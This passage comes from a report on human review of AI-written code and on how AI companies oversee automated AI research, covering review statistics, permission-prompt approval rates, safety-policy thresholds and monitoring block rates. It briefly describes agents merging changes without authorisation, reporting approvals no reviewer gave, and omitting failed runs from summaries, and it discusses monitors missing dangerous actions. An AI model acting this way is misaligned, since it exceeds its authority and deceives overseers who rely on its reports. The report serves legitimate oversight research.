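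The main remedy is to issue fewer false alarms. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can make clinicians override alerts out of habit and overlook the true ones. Some false alarms are avoidable. *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) examined 342,338 warnings at two Boston hospitals and found that 38.2 per cent of the recorded reactions did not involve the immune system. Many of these were side effects, such as an upset stomach.

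Hospitals have long known about the problem but have been slow to fix it. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* reports that the override rate for allergy warnings at two large medical centres rose from 83.3 per cent in 2004 to 87.6 per cent in 2013.

A coding agent's permission prompts resemble these warnings. They interrupt people in the middle of other work, mostly concern harmless actions, and can be dismissed with one click. The hospital figures can't predict how often engineers approve a dangerous command, but they are a reason to doubt that more prompts mean more control. A company could have its agent ask for permission only before risky commands, but it would then depend on its software to recognise them. Pull requests are less like warnings, because reviewing them is a recognised part of an engineer's job. They could become more like warnings if an AI reviewer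 added dozens of trivial comments to each one.

### Loss of skill

Even an attentive reviewer can't catch a fault they don't understand. In "Ironies of Automation", Bainbridge also pointed out that people keep their skills by using them. Automation takes away the routine work from which operators learn how a process behaves, but they must still take over when something unusual goes wrong. Operators of the most successful systems get the least practice, because failures are rare, and may need the most training.

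In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI help prevents people from acquiring a skill. They recruited 52 developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library (ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. All had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

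The developers who'd had the assistant scored 17 per cent lower, and they weren't significantly faster on average. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill of finding and diagnosing errors in code, which reviewers need. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the developers without the assistant learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

Quiz scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes, but averaged 39 per cent. The seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and averaged 65 per cent. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have been keener to learn. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects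 on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other learning experiments, where AI help often improves performance at the time but leaves people no better, or worse, when they later work without it. The outcome depends heavily on how they interact with the AI.

The experiment covered about an hour of learning something new, so it doesn't show whether, or how quickly, an engineer with fifteen years' experience would lose the ability to find faults. The risk is clearer for junior staff, who may have to review agents' work without having done much similar work themselves. It also applies to experts whenever the field changes, because their experience may not cover the newest methods.

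As a precaution, reviewers can do some of the work unaided, such as writing a reward function or analysing an experiment from the raw results. They can also ask the AI for explanations and then test those explanations themselves. How much practice a reviewer needs is unknown. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled and field studies of how AI-written pull requests affect reviewers' skills, particularly those of junior and mid-level staff.

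## What do records of code review show as AI writes more of the code?

Most experiments on reviewers last a few hours at most and use made-up tasks, while records from real projects cover years of ordinary work. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share each project's code in a repository, logs who opened each pull request, who approved it and what reviewers wrote. These logs show fairly well how much reviewing people do, but you can learn little from them about its quality. This was already true before agents wrote any code.

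### Review before coding agents

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched 17 developers and testers at Microsoft review code, surveyed 873 programmers and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Of the programmers, 44 per cent said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only 14 per cent of the comments concerned defects, mostly simple logic errors. Twice as many comments suggested improvements, such as making the code clearer.

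The reviewers struggled most to understand the change, especially why the author had made it. In the survey, 91 per cent said that unfamiliar files took longer to review. Most also said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, which was typically more detailed and more likely to expose subtle defects. When an agent writes the code, every file may be unfamiliar, even to the person who assigned the task.

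In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (2014), McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues looked for a link between code review and later defects in four releases of three open-source programs. For each component, they calculated the share of changes reviewed and counted the defects developers fixed in the six months after release. They controlled for other likely causes of defects, such as the component's size and past defects.

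Components with higher review coverage tended to have fewer defects, but coverage helped to explain the number of defects in only two of the four releases. In one release of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, 18 per cent of the fully reviewed components later had a defect, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. When McIntosh and colleagues compared only fully reviewed components, they found more defects in those where reviewers had approved more of the changes without discussion. This was true in all three releases with enough data.

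*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) repeated the analysis on the original data and on Google's Chrome browser, and found that the results depended heavily on which variables the researchers included. Models with no measures of review explained defects at least as well. One reason was that changes without discussion tended to be in files that already had many past defects, and those files went on to have more. A fall in discussion is therefore a reason to look more closely at a project, but it doesn't show that reviewers are letting more defects through.

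### Review in 2,135 open-source repositories

The largest study of review in AI projects is in the paper that proposes comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues collected pull requests from 224 organisations with public AI projects. They compared January to March 2024, before agents were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests. They counted a formal review by someone other than the author only if it came within eight weeks of the pull request's creation, so that recent pull requests wouldn't seem less reviewed just because they had had less time.

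To detect AI use, the researchers looked for three traces: a marker in the saved changes, such as the line "Generated with Claude Code"; an agent's own account as the author; and a standard prefix that some tools add to the name of the working copy. They found such traces in 17 per cent of the pull requests submitted in the last quarter. This is a minimum for AI use, because some tools leave no trace by default and some projects combine saved changes in a way that erases the markers. The pull requests without detected AI therefore probably include a good deal of AI-written code.

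Bodkin and colleagues separated out 42 accounts, which they call fleet operators, that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter, or about five per working day. They defined the group by volume alone, so it may include older kinds of automation as well as AI agents. The table gives the range of monthly figures for early 2024 and the figure for June 2026.

| Source of the change | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
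|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no AI detected | 77–78% | 79% | 3.9–4.1 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary accounts, AI detected | None detected | 71% | None detected | 1.4 |
| Bulk accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

The review rate for changes without detected AI stayed at about 80 per cent throughout. The rate for changes with detected AI was lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But this gap disappears when repositories are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of pull requests. With that weighting, both rates were 78 per cent in June 2026.

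Weighting can produce this gap, as an invented example shows. Suppose that ten people in one repository merge 100 AI changes, of which 80 are reviewed, and one person in another merges 100, of which 50 are reviewed. Counting every change equally gives a review rate of 65 per cent. Weighting the repositories by their number of contributors gives (10 × 80 + 1 × 50) / 11, or about 77 per cent. The real gap probably arises similarly, from repositories that merge many AI changes per contributor. The weighted rate is closer to what a typical contributor sees, but the unweighted rate is needed to measure how much code gets through without review.

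Bulk accounts affected the overall review rate more than AI-marked changes did. People reviewed about 77 per cent of all merged changes from ordinary accounts in both periods. With bulk accounts included, the rate fell from about 76 to 68 per cent, because these accounts' share of merged changes grew from 5 to 15 per cent and people reviewed a smaller share of their changes. Part of the decline in review of bulk accounts' changes reflects which repositories were in the sample. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, people still reviewed 44 per cent of these changes in June 2026, compared with 20 per cent in the full sample.

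### Fewer comments on each line

The number of review comments per line fell much more than review coverage did. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36 per cent as many comments per 1,000 lines on AI changes as they had on ordinary changes in early 2024. On changes without detected AI, they wrote 46 per cent as many. The study counted only comments that people attached to particular lines, in changes that someone had reviewed. Bodkin and colleagues see the decline as a possible sign that reviewers were paying less attention.

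The growth in code could by itself explain much of this fall. The study followed 337 regular contributors, and the median amount of code they submitted rose by 183 per cent, to 2.83 times its earlier level. If the number of comments had stayed the same, comments per unit of code would have fallen to 1 / 2.83, or about 35 per cent, of the earlier rate. That is close to the 36 per cent observed for AI changes and below the 46 per cent for the others. This check is rough because it compares a median across people with a rate pooled across all their changes.

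The study's monthly totals allow a better measure. Dividing both the comments and the lines by the number of reviewed pull requests shows whether the fall came from larger changes, fewer comments on each change, or both.

| Average for ordinary accounts | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
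| Comments per reviewed pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Reviewers wrote about 24 per cent fewer comments on each pull request, while the pull requests grew by 65 per cent or more. If reviewers had kept writing 1.45 comments on each, the growth in size alone would have cut the comment rate from 3.96 to 2.40 for pull requests without detected AI. That drop is about three quarters of the actual fall. Pull requests with and without detected AI each received almost exactly the same number of comments, and those with detected AI have a lower rate per line because they are longer.

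Larger changes don't make the fall harmless. McIntosh and colleagues treated a review as hasty if it went faster than 200 lines an hour. At that speed, the average reviewed change would have taken just under two hours in early 2024 and three hours in June 2026, or nearly four if it was an AI change. The study has no record of how long anyone spent reviewing, but unless reviewers now spend far more time on each change, they are spending less on each line. Some lines need little attention, since the count includes files that programs generate automatically.

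The comment counts also don't show which kinds of comments reviewers stopped making. If 14 per cent of comments still concern defects, as at Microsoft, a 24 per cent fall could remove all of those comments, or only remarks about style, which automatic tools now often make first. Someone would have to read a sample of comments from both periods to find out which happened. Reviewers also usually approve changes without commenting on particular lines. Only 20 to 26 per cent of the ordinary accounts' merged changes received any comment on a particular line, although people had formally reviewed more than three quarters of them. Some of the approvals without comments must be careful reviews of sound code, and others are probably rubber-stamping, but the log records both as approvals.

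### Pull requests from agents

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened themselves in fairly popular repositories, and found no recorded review for 61 per cent. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and people, human reviewers commented on the two at nearly the same rate, about 30 per cent of the agents' and 31 per cent of the people's. These figures are far below the 80 per cent in the study by Bodkin and colleagues, partly because Duma and colleagues counted comments and so treated an approval without a comment as no review.

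Human activity in those reviews differed more. In the same repositories, 26 per cent of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with under 2 per cent of human comments on people's pull requests. AI reviewers commented on about 65 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 49 per cent of the people's. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) cites a finding that automated review has overtaken human review in repositories that adopt coding agents. A count that combines human and automated reviews could therefore rise while people did less reviewing.

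Small differences in definition can change the result a lot. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) used the same public collection of agents' pull requests, but kept only closed ones in more popular repositories and looked for any human comment. Only 11 per cent of these pull requests had no human comment. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), OpenAI's Codex wrote nearly two thirds of the pull requests in the part of the collection that these studies use, so habits around one product could dominate the results.

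Some evidence suggests that people scrutinise AI's work more. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports that, across 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers looked harder or that the code needed more correction, but in either case the reviewers were not simply approving whatever AI wrote.

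*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that people also accept pull requests from agents less often than those from other people. Careful review does not explain all of the difference. In one study the paper summarises, most rejections happened because reviewers abandoned the pull request, someone had already submitted the same change, or automatic tests failed. In another, most rejected pull requests had no comments on any line of the code.

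Tracking code after it is merged is a better way to find faults that reviewers missed, but the evidence so far is ambiguous. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research in which programmers later modified agents' code less often than human code. When they did modify agents' code, they were more often correcting it than adapting it to new needs. More faults may have passed review, or people may be less inclined to build on agents' code. These explanations are hard to tell apart without the total number of corrections to each kind of code.

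### Approving an agent's commands

Pull requests come at the end of an agent's work. While the agent is working, the usual human check is the permission prompt. Only the companies that sell the agents can see how millions of people respond to these prompts, and the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them.

People turn off approval prompts more often as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, let it approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions. By their 750th session, users did so in over 40 per cent. They also interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of its turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), up from 5 per cent. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring. That is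 plausible, though only some of the interruptions corrected the agent. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to add missing context or make a correction, while 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

In August 2026 Anthropic published more data to support a change to Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts bypassed. The high approval rate proves little by itself, because most of the commands were probably safe. However, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presented for approval. They may have been changing their minds about what they wanted as well as spotting mistakes, but they were evidently reading the plans. Users may think more carefully when they are asked to make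 a few substantial decisions than when they are asked to make hundreds of small ones.

The same report describes an experiment that measured detection directly. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. This was a seeded defect, a known fault placed among real work to see whether reviewers find it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which would fit alarm fatigue. An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

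The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose files a command might delete. People who click quickly may also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which would exaggerate the decline. Even so, a detection rate of 13.6 per cent for an obviously dangerous command is very low. No independent study of comparable size exists. From 14 August, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. If the test results hold in ordinary use, the change makes users safer but removes a human approval step, so a measure that counted human approvals would record it as a loss of control.

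### Code inside AI companies

The open-source figures don't cover the code that matters most for automated AI research, which is private. AI companies have not published what share of their code changes people review, how long reviews take or how many comments reviewers write. Bodkin and colleagues also note that no leading company publishes a measure of whether its staff understand what their agents produce.

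The open-source figures could be too low or too high for these companies. Coverage would be 100 per cent at any company whose code system refuses unapproved changes. Colleagues also discuss changes in ways that leave no record. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers at Microsoft went to talk to the author in person 20 to 40 per cent of the time. But AI companies' staff use agents far more heavily than most open-source contributors appear to, and an engineer who runs many agents may resemble a bulk account more than an ordinary one. Anthropic has confirmed that the automatic check on commands is the default for its own staff as well.

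Beyond that, outsiders have only anecdotes, several of which Bodkin and colleagues quote. The OpenAI researcher roon said that relying on models to read other models' output was fairly recent, and thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Daniel Selsam, also at OpenAI, wrote that researchers were "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of work that models drive. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, wrote in July 2026 about the stage of AI adoption Anthropic had reached, which Bodkin and colleagues summarise as one where people manage by exception only.

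The four people who made these remarks know the work at first hand and agree with one another, but they are a tiny share of thousands of staff. Their remarks appear in a paper that argues for more auditing, and people who feel uneasy may be more likely to speak up. The remarks don't establish how many colleagues have stopped reading code, or whether those colleagues still read changes that affect training and safety. Someone who never reads the code might still test its behaviour thoroughly.

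The companies' code systems hold the records needed to measure review rates, the number of comments and the size of changes, as Bodkin and colleagues did with public data. Anyone using these records would have to check that the approvals in them were real. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce, found that agents sometimes merge changes without authorisation or report an approval that no reviewer gave. A company should therefore count approvals from its code system's log, not from an agent's account of its work.

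## What do AI companies' safety policies measure now?

AI companies publish safety policies, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began releasing regular figures on how much of their research AI carries out. These policies and figures are the main public evidence on how the companies control automated AI research, though neither was designed to measure human approval. AI companies have not published review counts from their code systems' logs.

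A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules on what it will do when its models reach dangerous capabilities. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have adopted one. Most of the policies depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that require stronger safeguards. For automated AI research, a threshold could be a task that a model can do, a job it can replace, or a speed-up in AI progress. All of these measure what the AI contributes, but not how much of its work people review. Experts could be reviewing every material change, or none, whether or not a company has crossed the threshold.

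### Anthropic's threshold

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It has one threshold for automated AI research, which the company's models can cross in two ways, one of which is becoming able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost. The policy defines competitive as within a factor of five.

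The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI's overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be twice the fastest the company has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Automation must plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

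Doubling the rate of progress is hard because a company would have to make two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a company uses three times as much computing power as the year before and its methods become three times as efficient, which together increase effective scale ninefold. Two such years would increase it 81-fold (9 × 9), so the company would have to achieve that increase in one year. Doubling the productivity of its researchers would not necessarily be enough, because research also depends on other things, such as chips.

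Anthropic revised this part of the threshold in July to clarify how it applies when AI helps a great deal but overall progress is no faster than before. Suppose good ideas become harder to find, so that progress without AI would have slowed to half its old rate, and agents bring it back up to the old rate. AI has then doubled the pace of research, but the company has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of a process in which AI improves itself faster and faster. The company concedes that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". Under the revised threshold, agents could also take over most of the research, and people could stop reviewing it, without dramatic acceleration occurring.

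From March 2025, Anthropic's policy included an earlier warning, a separate threshold for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research work. Anthropic (2026) determined on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but added that ruling it out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than the company would like. To make less depend on this judgement, it had already promised a sabotage risk report for each new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Two weeks after the determination, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The current version has no threshold for entry-level work, though Anthropic notes in it that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

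Research does not automatically stop when a model crosses the current threshold. The policy lists Anthropic's plans, including ambitious security projects, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and an "eyes on everything" system, which would log all critical AI development and use AI to look for problems in the logs. If a risk report on such a model leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must see the fuller version and comment publicly.

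Anthropic commits to delaying development in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, and this commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic cannot yet match them. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. That may be right, but these conditions may rarely hold when competition is strongest, so the threshold could have little effect on the speed of research at those times.

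In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace of progress at roughly double its earlier rate, with wide uncertainty. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not carry out the assessment, thought it showed that Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold. Under the policy, however, a model crosses the threshold only if Anthropic determines that it has.

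### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can fully automate AI research. An early sign of this would be an agent that is better than human research scientists, and a late sign would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

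OpenAI's late sign requires a much larger speed-up than Anthropic's threshold does. If progress tripled, probably because of AI, a company could be past Anthropic's threshold and still well short of OpenAI's late sign. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic's policy measures overall capabilities and OpenAI's measures the time between generations of models.

At High, OpenAI must meet a set security standard. At Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI had not specified those safeguards, and the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has. On paper, this is a stronger consequence than any in Anthropic's policy. But OpenAI can end the halt by writing the missing standard, which need not include human review.

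The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, oversees the framework and recommends safeguards. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the published safety assessment of GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, had outside evaluators for every category except self-improvement. Several outside bodies tested the model's abilities in biology and hacking. OpenAI has shown some willingness to act before it is certain. It restricted work on its Astra model after concluding only that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Applying the same approach to self-improvement would be harder, because the evidence lies in how the company itself works, which outsiders cannot easily check.

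Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version had two for machine-learning research. A model reached the first if its use had made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. The current version, 3.1 (April 2026), still has levels for machine-learning research but groups them with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It also introduced lower "tracked" levels, one of which concerns a model's stealth and its awareness of its own situation.

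A model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, a documented argument that the company has reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. According to ConductAtlas, a corporate governance body must approve the safety case before general release, and the framework recommends particularly high security for models that reach the machine-learning research levels. Google DeepMind (2025) extended the approach to large internal deployments of these models, which can include using one to build its successor. The assessment *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new version overall but criticises its reliance on the company's own judgement and its limited accountability to outsiders.

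Some other developers cover the subject more briefly. Amazon's 2025 framework had a threshold for models that could replace human researchers in developing frontier models, and Microsoft's 2025 framework included AI research in a category for autonomous expert-level work.

| Threshold | Wording in short | Quantity | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | A job | Plans for security, logging and behaviour tests; delay only in certain competitive situations |
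| Anthropic, acceleration | Progress doubles, probably because of automation, and seems likely to keep accelerating | A speed-up | The same |
| OpenAI, High | Every researcher has the equivalent of a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | A job | Stronger security |
| OpenAI, Critical | AI research is fully automatic, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time | A job or a speed-up | Safeguards during development; a halt until OpenAI specifies them |
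| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster | A speed-up | Strong security; a safety case, including for large internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI | A job | The same |

None of these thresholds is a task, although the companies use test tasks as evidence. Anthropic's first policy used a benchmark of work that takes an expert two to eight hours as a threshold. The company made that threshold a checkpoint in 2024 because it no longer thought that such abilities alone called for stronger safeguards.

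### No minimum of human review

No policy in the table sets a minimum share of changes that people must review. In its recommendations for the whole industry, Anthropic suggests "internal compartmentalization, restriction, and code review" to limit an AI's opportunities for sabotage. It does not specify how much code should be reviewed or whether the reviewers should be human, so a company could follow the advice with an AI reviewer. Anthropic came closer to such a requirement in October 2024, when its planned security measures included mandatory review of production code, the code that runs its live systems. That plan was non-binding and was meant to protect the files that contain a model.

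The policies require approval from people near the top of the company. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers of the company's models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, must also approve a report if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' AI is just as dangerous.

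Executive approval is a potentially powerful gate because a refusal could stop a whole model. But executives rely on evidence from people and systems lower in the company, and by the time a model crosses the threshold, AI agents may be producing much of it. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its policy and recommends that developers allow for the possibility that AI has manipulated key evidence. Executives would have better grounds for their decision if a reviewer had checked the original experiments, but the policy doesn't specify how many experiments anyone should check.

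### A survey of 16 people

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field, including AI. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report, with access to some unpublished material, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

The main evidence was a survey of Anthropic staff. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied on it because its models scored too high on most of its autonomy tests for the tests to show what the models still could not do. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because only sixteen people took part, the questions were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

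A sample of 16 people is too small to rule out a sizeable minority view. If 18 per cent of a large staff held a view, the chance that none of 16 people chosen at random would hold it is 0.82¹⁶, or about 4 per cent. Sixteen answers of "no" would therefore be fairly good evidence against a figure above 18 per cent, but not against a lower one. At a company with thousands of staff, that could still mean hundreds of people, and they may be the ones who use the model most skilfully.

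People also judge AI's effect on their work badly, and a larger sample would not fix that. Averaging more answers makes the estimate more precise but does not remove any error that respondents share. In an earlier METR trial, run in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when the tools had actually made them 19 per cent slower. Those tools were far weaker than today's, but the trial shows how far belief can differ from measurement.

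METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, improve the framing, offer more detailed answer choices, and publish other evidence that would give earlier warning.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied mostly on evidence from after the model's release, namely its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. That evidence is reassuring about Opus 4.6, but a company deciding whether to start using a more capable model will not have such evidence yet.

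Staff surveys might work better for measuring human review. Reviewers are more likely to know whether they opened the list of experiments before their last approval than whether a model could replace a colleague. They could still misremember or be reluctant to admit that they didn't open it, so a company would need to compare their answers with its logs.

Outside review of these reports remains largely optional. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that by the time of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had gained the power to request an outside review but had not used it.

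### AI "leads" 26 per cent of research at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic replaced the opinions of 16 people with a much larger measurement exercise. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for how much of the company's research is done by AI, how the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. The best-known result is that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish these measures regularly.

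*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic rated AI's role in its work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, of which 378 were the most specific. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI took part. A separate Claude model used these findings to rate each kind of task on Epoch AI's 0-to-5 scale.

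| Level on Epoch AI's scale | Share of measured work, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| 5, autonomous | None |
| 4, leads | About 26% |
| 3, collaborates | At least 64% |
| 0 to 2 | Less than 10% |

The share at level 4 was under 1 per cent in February. If Anthropic rated both months the same way, the rise is too large for a few wrong ratings to explain.

The exact share is less certain. If each of the 378 specific categories counted equally, 26 per cent would be about 98 of them. If the model had rated a third of those one level too high, the true share would be about 17 per cent. An AI can rate thousands of tasks using the same instructions, and its ratings aren't biased by worry about losing a job. But two copies of Claude may make the same mistake about a record, and both rely on what people wrote down. If an engineer writes "Claude ran the comparison" and leaves out the hour spent checking it,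 the work will look more automated than it was. Anthropic could check for these errors by having outside researchers rate a sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and by interviewing the people who did the work.

We would learn little about approval even if the ratings were perfect. At level 4, by definition, a person supervises the work and approves the output, so someone should be approving all of the work in the 26 per cent. The figure does not show whether that person examines the evidence or approves the output without checking it, so it would probably stay the same if every reviewer at Anthropic started to read twice as carefully.

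### What a block rate leaves out

Anthropic's measurements of oversight come closer to showing how much human approval constrains automated AI research and development. The company runs about 30,000 agents at once. In August 2026 these agents made more than a billion decisions. Software checked their actions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000.

People could not have done this job by approving every action. Someone who approved one action every five seconds, for 160 hours a month, would approve about 115,000 a month. Approving a billion actions in a month would take nearly 8,700 people working full time at that rate, and they would probably be paying little attention by the end of the first day.

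The block rate depends on how often agents try something dangerous, how many of those attempts the software catches, and how often it stops a harmless action by mistake. One block in 47,000 decisions therefore doesn't mean that agents did something wrong only once in 47,000 decisions. That rate amounts to about 21,000 blocks in a billion decisions, and the invented cases below all produce that number.

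| Dangerous actions attempted | Share the software catches | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 100% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 200,000 | 10% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 180,000 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0 |

A fall in the block rate would be just as ambiguous, because agents might be behaving better or the software might be missing more of their dangerous actions. To tell these cases apart, Anthropic would have to publish the share of known dangerous actions that the software detects and the share of its blocks that were justified.

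The rate also depends on whether it is counted per decision or per task. If a typical task takes 1,000 decisions, one block in 47,000 decisions could mean a block in about one task in 47. The software also looks for dangerous actions, and research can go wrong in other ways. For example, an agent that leaves failed runs out of its summary may never do anything that a monitor would block.

A second system examines what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People review the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000 of those flagged. Fifty may be enough if the software ranks them well, because a person can learn more from the worst 50 than from 50 chosen at random. But if the software gives a serious case a low priority, nobody may read it. Anthropic could estimate how often this happens by having people also read a random sample of the rest.

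The 50 transcripts are only part of the human review at the company. Engineers also review their own agents' work and each other's pull requests, but the published measures do not count how much. People who read a transcript afterwards are monitoring the work rather than approving it.

The compute measurements cover a single week in July and show how much compute goes to safety research, which has no direct connection with human approval. Anthropic warns that safety work often needs less compute than training, so a small share of compute does not necessarily mean a small effort.

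Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk-assessment teams', and monitor these measures. That would help with the ratings and the block rate, but it might do less to inform the public. METR had unusually deep access for its November assessment and could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. Outsiders have also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and found gaps.

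### Task success at OpenAI

OpenAI measures which tasks its agents complete. In September 2026 the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Longer tasks still needed substantial direction, since people had stepped in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

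Longer tasks are more likely to include at least one intervention, even if nothing else differs. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a person steps in during any hour of work, the chance of at least one intervention is 10 per cent for a one-hour task and about 47 per cent (1 − 0.9⁶) for a six-hour task. A higher figure for long tasks therefore does not show that people watch them more closely, or that agents make more mistakes per hour. Interventions per hour of work would be a fairer comparison, and a record of what each intervention changed would be better still.

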